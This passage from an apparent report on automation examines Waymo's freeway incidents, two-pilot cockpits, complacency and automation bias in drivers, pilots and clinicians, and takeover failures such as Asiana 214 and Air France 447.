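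Waymo ran into trouble on freeways. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel, according to its filing with NHTSA (2026), and later resumed the service. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it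 has corrected the problem.

Waymo then issued two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts 11 incidents in such lanes between October 1 and November 9. Nobody was hurt, but at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). NHTSA is also investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after an update that the company had presented as the remedy.

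These incidents don't quite fit Hart's question about unanticipated circumstances. Waymo's designers foresaw in general that cars would meet construction zones and stopped school buses, but their software still mishandled particular cases. This may be the more troublesome problem, because listing every kind of hazard in advance would not solve it.

A driverless car can stop and wait for help, and its operator can withdraw it from roads where it performs badly. These are partial answers to both of Hart's questions, and so far they have been good enough for city streets. Because every car uses the same software, three cars can make the same mistake in the same place on the same day, as they did on Route 101, but one update can also correct the whole fleet. Waymo finished its update on hand signals before it filed the recall.

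Mindell's forecast that driverless cars would be confined to niches has therefore failed. His suggestion that removing the driver would not improve safety has also failed, at least on city streets. The forecasts about acceptance have not been very accurate either. Hundreds of thousands of passengers a week ride in the cars, although nobody has fully answered Hart's questions. A regulator, rather than passengers, refused to accept the cars on freeways.

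It is not yet clear whether driverless cars are the most successful kind of automated car. In February Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, roughly one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive. Far more people own cars with partial automation. Hart's forecast was about widespread use, which driverless cars have not reached by this measure.

A weaker form of Mindell's thesis, that there are still people somewhere in the network, also holds. Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to give remote assistance, and submersibles also have people in their networks. But this version of the thesis could become impossible to refute. Every machine has people who build it, repair it and decide where it goes, and if all of them count, no machine could ever be fully autonomous. A more informative test is whether anyone continuously watches or steers a particular car, and nobody does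 this for a driverless Waymo.

The stronger part of the thesis is Mindell's point, made about crowded airspace, that machines struggle most when they have to fit in with people. Waymo's troubles in November involved road crews, highway patrol cars and an officer's hand signals, not steering or braking.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

Automation can reduce the number of people needed in an airliner's cockpit. On a long flight in the 1940s, the crew might have included a navigator and a radio operator, but better equipment later made both unnecessary. The flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel, lasted longer. Pilots' unions fought to keep a third crew member, but in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new generation of airliners safely. The number has stayed at two for about forty years, although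 automation has kept improving.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a modest next step, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), using interviews, a large survey and experiments in two airliner simulators. It concluded that a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated".

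Their reasons mostly concern the pilots rather than the autopilot. The lone pilot might fall ill. One simulation study suggested that a colleague in the next seat notices this in about 90 seconds on average, and sensors are not yet as reliable, particularly when the illness is subtle. A colleague can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask what is wrong. The lone pilot also has nobody to cross-check entries and decisions, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that makes up for this. The sleeping pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, but in the simulator most crews found it hard to keep to the recovery period, and some pilots thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency. The lone pilot may also need the toilet, because the manufacturers had in mind solo stretches of two to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots go a little more than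 two hours between visits on average.

Rutten and colleagues found that the plan had not been proven safe, but they did not show that it is dangerous. They could not evaluate some of the manufacturers' planned systems because the manufacturers had not supplied the details. EASA decided that it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend flying large airliners with a single pilot, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

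The study gives little support to people who cite the two-pilot cockpit as evidence that cars will always need drivers. The second pilot is largely a safeguard against the failings of the first, such as fainting or falling asleep, and a driverless car has no driver who could fail in these ways. The study is more relevant to partial automation, where the driver, like a single pilot, works alone. Hart's questions better explain why an airliner needs any pilot at all.

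Taxi companies also have a much stronger financial incentive to remove drivers than airlines have to remove pilots, so the caution in aviation is a poor guide to what taxi companies will do. An airline spreads the cost of two pilots over a hundred or more passengers, while a taxi firm pays a driver to carry one or two. Rutten and colleagues expected no significant savings from the manufacturers' plan unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

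### Spacecraft since Apollo

The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system, but in 135 flights no crew used it to land. On the third flight, the system flew the Shuttle down to about 125 feet. The crew then took over, and the switch to manual control set off a severe oscillation.

Newer spacecraft rely much more on automation. SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which has carried astronauts to the International Space Station since 2020, normally docks by itself while the crew monitors it. Orion, the capsule that took four astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission in April 2026, also flies itself most of the time, unlike the Apollo capsules, according to Aerospace America. Orion has one hand controller for turning the craft and another for moving it in any direction, and backup switches in case a controller or display fails. Its commander, Reid Wiseman, told NASA before the flight that a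 crew member could take the controls if something went wrong.

The Artemis II crew flew Orion by hand mainly to test the controls. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*, they spent about 70 minutes approaching and backing away from a discarded rocket stage, and then Orion fired its thrusters automatically to depart. Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) describes another manual test, lasting 41 minutes, that the two astronauts led on April 4. Together the tests took less than two hours of a roughly ten-day mission. NASA wanted to know how Orion handles because later crews may have to dock it with a lunar lander.

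This is some way from the "perfect five". The crew's share of the flying fell a long way between Apollo and Orion, in the field that gave Mindell his best example. The crew has kept the ability to take over, and that may be the more durable part of the pattern. But keeping that ability costs little when astronauts are already on board to explore. A taxi company that wanted a capable person ready at the wheel would have to pay for one on every trip.

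### Who decides in medicine and schools

In medicine, a hospital or clinic usually chooses the software, though clinicians can reject its advice. Patients have less say, and they may not know that a program has examined their scan. A few machines besides IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, act without waiting for a clinician. Some insulin pumps read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose every few minutes. A patient who agrees to an implanted defibrillator, a much older and simpler kind of automation, has no say over each shock. The device delivers one when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, because the patient could die before a doctor arrived.

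Each of these machines has a narrow job, and a clinician has usually chosen the patient and remains responsible for the wider treatment. Their use suggests that full autonomy in medicine is possible and useful for individual tasks, especially where a person would be too slow or specialists are scarce. It provides little evidence about whether a machine could take over a patient's whole care.

Schools have less control over the adoption of automation than airlines or hospitals do. A school can choose a tutoring program, and a pupil cannot easily refuse one that a teacher assigns. But pupils started using general-purpose chatbots on their own, and a school that bans chatbots can do little to stop pupils from using them at home.

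The three claims about autonomy also apply unusually to education, where full autonomy can be possible and acceptable to the people using it but still less useful. A chatbot can write an entire essay without help, and many pupils are happy to let it, but that defeats the purpose of setting the essay. This argument doesn't extend to drawing up a timetable or marking a multiple-choice test, where the school only needs the result.

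## Watching a system that rarely fails

When a machine does most of a job, the people who remain usually have to watch it and catch its mistakes. Bainbridge thought this was nearly impossible to do well. Later research mostly supports her, but it also shows that people miss a machine's failures for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Vigilance decline is a fall in the share of signals a person detects as a watch goes on. Mind wandering is thinking about something other than the task, and it can start in the first minute. Both can occur without automation, for example in a guard watching an empty car park. Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works, so it depends on the person's experience of that machine. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Even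 a radiologist who studies a scan closely can show automation bias by deferring to the software's wrong label.

### Experiments on watching

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be. He devised a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white dial, one step every second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

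Participants missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes and did not recover during the session. A break restored their performance completely. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from this research.

Another group watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. When it came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rate rose sharply. Shalev concludes that sustained watching is beyond human capacity, but the effect of the message suggests that people had stopped using some of the capacity they had. Mackworth also told some participants more about the stakes, saying to expect more signals while an aircraft was in a danger zone, but they did no better.

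*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which people had automation to rely on, unlike in Mackworth's clock test. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed low or high throughout, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

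After about 20 minutes, participants with the unchanging routine were much worse at catching its failures than participants whose routine kept changing. But when people only had to monitor, they did it very well, however reliable the routine was. So these participants were able to monitor, and stopped when other work competed for their attention and the routine gave them no reason to look. A rest break restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers, but it would not obviously help here.

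To get results within two hours, the experimenters needed malfunctions to be far more frequent than they are in an airliner. The word "complacency" also implies that people checked too little, but a low detection rate can't establish that without a standard for how much checking is enough. If a gauge fails once a century, for example, ignoring it may be a sensible use of attention.

### Pilots whose job is to monitor

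Professional monitoring is less monotonous than Mackworth's clock. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, serve as the pilot monitoring in a full-motion simulator. A routine duty of that role is to call out as the aircraft approaches each assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 calls (25 percent) with an experimenter sitting right behind them, and only one pilot made every call.

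The pilots did not get worse with time. Each stretch of flying lasted only about 16 minutes, but in laboratory studies most of the decline usually comes within the first 15. The pilots could seldom stare at an instrument for that long, because they kept having to answer the radio or work the equipment. Those interruptions also made them miss calls. They made 82 percent of the calls when they were only monitoring, but 42 percent when they were busy with something else at the moment a call was due.

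About every two minutes, the experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36 percent of the time it was unrelated to the flight. The pilots were fairly good at saving these thoughts for quiet moments. During the approach, controllers left gaps between instructions, and 32 of 38 stray thoughts fell in those gaps and seemed to do no harm. During the arrival, one altitude followed directly after another. When asked just after a call was due, pilots who reported a stray thought had made 68 percent of those calls, compared with 91 percent for pilots who were thinking about the flight.

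The monitoring role itself seemed to make pilots' minds wander more. With the automation at its highest setting, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring had almost the same work to do, yet pilots' minds wandered 41 percent of the time when monitoring and 21 percent when flying. Pilots' minds may also wander more when a flight is going well. In an earlier simulator experiment, 18 pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21 percent of the time when the descent was going to plan and 7 percent when they were missing their targets.

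These are small groups of pilots, a third of the missed calls had no identifiable cause, and a missed call is much less serious than an accident. But airlines introduced the calls to help prevent accidents. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after its crew, absorbed in a burned-out indicator light, failed to notice that it was descending. Airlines responded by making one pilot formally responsible for monitoring. Adding more people to monitor the flight does not solve the problem either. Casner and Schooler point to an airliner that crashed at San Francisco in 2013 with four pilots in the cockpit. None of them noticed that the speed had fallen too low, although an instrument in plain view displayed it.

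### A silent alarm

Automation bias includes assuming that nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded. On August 31, 1988, the crew of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 tried to take off from Dallas–Fort Worth without extending the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The plane barely left the ground, and 14 of the 108 people on board died. During the checklist, a crew member had given the standard reply for the flaps even though they were not set. A warning horn should have sounded when the pilots pushed the throttles forward, but a fault kept it silent.

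Investigators blamed both the failed warning and the crew's poor discipline, which included chatting at length before take-off. The crew may have been relying on the alarm, as people often say, because a crew that expects a horn to catch a mistake has less reason to look at the lever. But crews also rush through checklists when they have no alarm, so nobody can be sure that this crew would have been more careful without one.

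### Why a much better machine may be only slightly safer

An invented example shows how much these lapses can matter. A system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the people watching it catch 90 percent of its errors, so an error goes uncaught once in 100,000 hours. Engineers then improve the system until it errs only once in 100,000 hours. The watchers hardly ever see an error, so their attention slips and they catch only 20 percent. An error now goes uncaught once in 125,000 hours. The system makes errors a tenth as often, but the rate of uncaught errors has fallen by only a fifth.

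The general rule is simple:

uncaught errors per hour = machine errors per hour × share of errors that people miss

An improvement makes uncaught errors more frequent if the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the machine's error rate shrinks. That can't happen in this example, because the error rate shrinks tenfold and the share missed, which starts at 10 percent, can grow at most tenfold. It could happen with a smaller improvement. If the system still made one error in 50,000 hours and the watchers fell to catching 20 percent, an uncaught error would happen once in 62,500 hours, which is worse than before. If the watchers had kept catching 90 percent, the tenfold improvement would have reduced uncaught errors to one in a million hours.

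The watchers' contribution shrinks even faster than their attention. They caught nine errors in every 100,000 hours at first, but catch only one in every 500,000 hours after the tenfold improvement. An employer might well ask why it still pays them, since without them the rate of uncaught errors would rise only from one in 125,000 hours to one in 100,000.

Nobody knows how often people catch errors this rare. Someone who watched the improved system for 2,000 hours a year would wait 50 years, on average, to see one. The laboratory results support the direction of the effect, but estimates of its size in a highly reliable system are mostly guesswork.

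### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at full speed, eight days apart, and killed three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways but requires them to keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, the system gives an alert. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts get stronger and the system eventually brakes. A glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarts the count.

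The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructed what each driver was doing. The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane, and its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. A car travelling ahead of a Ford changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at about 75 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

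The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. His glances at the road totalled one second, and each was too short for him to recognise a stopped car. But each glance restarted the count, so the software classified him as attentive. Over the last 30 seconds he had looked away for between 14 and 20 seconds. The system had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he had looked up both times.

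The second crash happened in a work zone in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone when it crashed, killing both men. Its driver had been drinking and had probably also used cannabis. The software recorded her as watching the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A camera image shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

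Investigators sat someone in the same position in a similar car and had them look at a phone. The software recorded them as looking at the windscreen every time, because the camera points at the driver's face and can't see what is in front of the driver.

Neither car braked. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking systems of this generation to recognise a stationary vehicle in such conditions. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles by design, because at long range it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake for no reason. The choice is defensible, but the owner's manual doesn't mention it. A driver who has seen the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic hundreds of times has good reason to expect it to slow for a stopped car too.

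The NTSB's probable cause for the San Antonio crash was distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. For the Philadelphia crash, it cited the driver's impairment, her overreliance on the system and her distraction, probably by a phone. It also found that her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph over the limit.

The investigators asked Ford to make its camera system add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. They also wanted BlueCruise to work only when automatic emergency braking is on, and to limit speeding more tightly. They asked the regulator, NHTSA, to require driver monitoring that keeps drivers engaged, and to require cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash. Manufacturers often don't know about crashes involving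 their systems. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the other crash a month later from the investigators.

Overreliance on BlueCruise is an inference here, because nobody recorded how these two people drove without it, and drunk or distracted drivers crash ordinary cars every day. The crashes show more firmly that a camera system can classify an inattentive driver as attentive. In both cases the alerts worked only in that the drivers looked up.

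### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT ran two studies that recorded ordinary drivers over several weeks, which the IIHS reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

In one study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the partial automation on than when they drove unaided. The researchers divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. In two of the groups, drivers were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, as we would expect if they were becoming complacent. Drivers in the last group were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system, from the beginning of the month to the end. Some of the difference from unaided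 driving may arise because drivers switch the automation on when they want to do something else, such as eat.

The other study followed 14 people for a month as they drove a Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked for attention only by detecting slight turns of the wheel from the driver's hands. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

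Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per mile rose by 26 percent, while escalations to the stronger alarms fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the system and how little it required of them. As the month went on, they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the reminders. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so drivers evidently vary a great deal.

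Participants in the 1993 laboratory experiment neglected the monitoring because they had other flying tasks to do, whereas these drivers found their own distractions. Edwin Hutchins, who wrote with Casner and Norman about partial automation, argued in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* that nobody would buy a partially automated car just to monitor it. Pilots can't choose their duties in this way, and a colleague beside them would notice if they stopped monitoring.

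IIHS concludes from the Tesla study that escalating reminders are very good at changing what drivers do, but that the change has to amount to real attention. Cameras are an improvement on steering-wheel sensors, since a driver can nudge a wheel without looking up, but the San Antonio driver passed a camera's checks with glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already requires cars to detect repeated short glances away from the road to earn its top safety rating. No one yet knows whether the stricter standard prevents crashes.

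IIHS (2024) found no rise in crashes with partial automation, though one might be expected if people stop watching a system that sometimes fails. It did not find much of a benefit either. Insurance claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 percent lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, and partial automation brought no further reduction. It also brought no further reduction for BMWs and Minis, after allowing for their other safety features.

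Police records showed fewer crashes among Rogues with partial automation, but the automation may not have been the reason. These cars had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while Rogues with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking but no lane centering had 54 percent fewer. The apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would have had little use for it. The cars that had it were also more likely to have better headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest after dark.

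The data do not show whether the automation was on during a crash. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The result is consistent with the worked example, in which drivers' behavior offsets most of the safety gained from a better machine. It is equally consistent with automation that steers well but had little potential to prevent crashes. It counts against the strongest version of the worry, that drivers trust partial automation so much that driving becomes much more dangerous.

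### A professional watcher in Tempe

The drivers in these studies were amateurs, but when Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, each car carried an employee whose main job was to watch the road and step in if needed. One of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark street. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The employee, whom prosecutors later charged, had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

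Investigators attributed the crash to the employee's distraction. They listed Uber's failure to deal adequately with complacency in its test drivers as one of the contributing causes. Some months earlier, the company had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. A camera in the car filmed the employee, but managers seldom looked at the recordings.

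Being paid to watch evidently did not keep this employee watching. The job involved little besides monitoring, without the radio calls and checklists that break up a pilot's watch, and the car handled the same streets for hours without trouble. Yet the car was a prototype that made mistakes far more often than an airliner's autopilot, so if this was complacency, a machine does not have to be very reliable to cause it.

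### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical AI advises more often than it acts, so the main danger is automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

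The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Experience reduced the influence of a wrong suggestion but did not eliminate it. The fake AI was wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to an error, not how often they would encounter one in practice.

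Randomised trials have since tested wrong advice on doctors in other specialties. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing trouble. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly. An ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting what the model had relied on. This explanation might have shown them that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, but it made no significant difference.

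Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested another popular remedy, training. Their 44 doctors in Pakistan had all taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average and the others 85 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

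Doctors working from written cases can't examine the patient or order another test, and no one is harmed if they are wrong. They might be more careful on a ward, but they would also be busier, and in the 1993 experiment competing work made people stop checking.

### Whether the human check adds accuracy

Hospitals usually keep a clinician in charge because they assume that a person and an AI together will make fewer mistakes than the AI alone. That is true only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce by overruling the AI when it is right. Suppose an AI gets 95 cases in 100 right. If the clinician corrects one of its five errors but overrules it in two of the cases it got right, the total falls to 94. As the AI improves, the clinician has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule a correct answer.

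Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with their usual reference sources. The median scores were almost the same, at 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt written by the researchers, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors had little practice with the tool and may have used it like a search engine, so part of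 the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it probably reflects how they prompted it rather than how they checked its answers. But newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, which makes it harder for a doctor's corrections to improve the results overall.

A study of breast screening in real patients had a more encouraging result. Dembrower and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers calculated that screening would have found 246 cancers with the AI as the only reader, 250 with two radiologists, and 261 with one radiologist and the AI.

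The human reader helped here, probably because the radiologist and the AI read each scan separately before anyone compared their answers. Their mistakes were partly different, so each caught some cancers that the other had missed. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark first tends to repeat its mistakes, as in Dratsch's experiment. Finding the 15 extra cancers required a radiologist to read every scan, and a health service might find more cancers by using that time in some other way. Still, independent reading is the most promising way for a hospital to get a human check that does more than reassure people.

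### Where the problem carries over, and where it stops

Complacency also occurs in partially automated cars, where it is probably more dangerous than in aircraft because drivers have less time to recover and no copilot to notice a problem. In medicine, experiments have found automation bias in beginners, experts and doctors trained in AI. The evidence for vigilance decline is weaker. Casner and Schooler's pilots did not show it, and few drivers or doctors watch an uneventful display for half an hour without interruption. Radiologists who read hundreds of mostly normal screening scans come closest to doing so.

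A pupil who copies a chatbot's wrong answer also shows automation bias, and is less able than the radiologist to catch the error, because checking the answer takes knowledge that the pupil is at school to acquire. But the mistake itself, such as a wrong date in a history essay, usually does little harm, and a teacher may correct it.

All of these problems require someone who is supposed to be watching, and nobody on board a driverless taxi is. A passenger who falls asleep is not complacent, because they are not expected to check anything. Remote staff can make mistakes too, but they do not watch each car continuously. In terms of the worked example, people on board always miss 100 percent of the car's errors. Every error reaches the street, so the car has to be much better than one with a driver to fall back on. But making the car ten times as reliable also makes the street ten times as safe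 from its errors, because nobody inside becomes less attentive as the car improves.

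## Taking back control

In a takeover, a person resumes a task that automation was performing. They must notice that something is wrong, understand what the system is doing, and act while there is still time. A louder alarm can help them notice the problem but not understand it.

People do not always meet these requirements in that order. A driver may brake before working out what the car has done, which is usually sensible. Pilots have no equivalent first move, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air and a control movement that saves it in one situation can destroy it in another.

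### Noticing and understanding

Inattention is one reason people miss a problem, but automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, so the pilots did not realise how far out of balance the aircraft was. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

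Sometimes the warning goes to the wrong place. Hart's *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* describes a 2009 collision on the Metrorail system in Washington, D.C. The train-control system briefly lost track of a stopped train. An alarm sounded in the dispatch centre, but the same alarm went off several hundred times a day and staff largely ignored it. No alarm sounded in the train behind, which automatically accelerated. Its operator saw the stopped train too late to brake, and died along with eight passengers.

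Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A pilot may read an airspeed of 112 knots without realising that this is too slow, or realise it without foreseeing that the aircraft will come down short of the runway.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested whether automation reduces situation awareness. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. Some had more control over the decisions than others. When the program failed, participants with poor awareness took longer to decide for themselves. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause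 of the loss was the change from making decisions to passively receiving them. The experiment was too short for anyone's skills to fade, so it suggests that a person can be slow to take over without losing any skill.

But awareness does not guarantee good performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found only a moderate link between how aware people were and how well they did the task.

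Mode confusion is a narrower problem, since it concerns only what the automation is set to do. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, explained why it had become more common. On a simple machine, a mode error is usually an action, such as pressing a button that would have been right in a different mode. But cockpit automation can change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. The error is then often a failure to act, because the pilots don't notice the change.

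The older kind of error still happens. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, and Endsley lists it as a possible mode error. The same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The pilots may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep.

### Asiana 214

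On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather with hardly any wind. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat in the next seat. The radio signal that guides aircraft down at the correct angle was off for maintenance, though lights beside the runway still showed whether an aircraft was too high or too low. The NTSB reconstructed what happened:

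1. At about 1,600 feet, less than a minute and a half before the crash, the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change". But the crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, so the automation added power and started to climb.
2. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, moving the levers by hand put the auto-throttle into "hold", which leaves them wherever the pilot has put them. A label on the instrument panel changed, but nobody in the cockpit noticed.
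3. The aircraft descended steeply. At 500 feet its speed was close to the target of 137 knots but falling fast, with the engines still idling. The pilot believed that the auto-throttle would maintain the speed.
4. The aircraft sank below the correct path. The pilot raised the nose to stretch the descent, which cost more speed.
5. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, and jet engines take several seconds to build up power from idle. The tail hit the seawall in front of the runway.

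Three of the 307 people on board died. Nothing had broken, and the auto-throttle had done what Boeing designed it to do. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but found that the automation's complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it had also contributed. Hart, then a member of the NTSB, uses the crash as an example of designers giving too little thought to the people who will operate a system. He adds that the pilot's manual flying had become rusty.

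Mode confusion explains why the pilot did not add power, but not why nobody checked the airspeed. The crew were relying on the auto-throttle to maintain the airspeed, so their false belief about what it was doing and their poor monitoring reinforced each other. A pilot who was unsure what the auto-throttle was doing would have had more reason to check.

### Air France 447

The Asiana crew ran out of time. Air France 447 is a harder case to explain, because its crew had more than four minutes.

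On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest, and two less experienced pilots were in control. Ice blocked all three airspeed probes. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot and auto-throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

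An alarm alerted the pilots immediately, and one of them took the controls within seconds. The aircraft was still flying level and would probably have stayed level if the pilot had held its attitude and power steady. Instead the pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed, stalled and began to fall, and the pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

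The speed readings had returned within about a minute. The captain was back in the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but he did not recognise the stall either. The warning system made the stall harder to recognise. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough to restart the warning.

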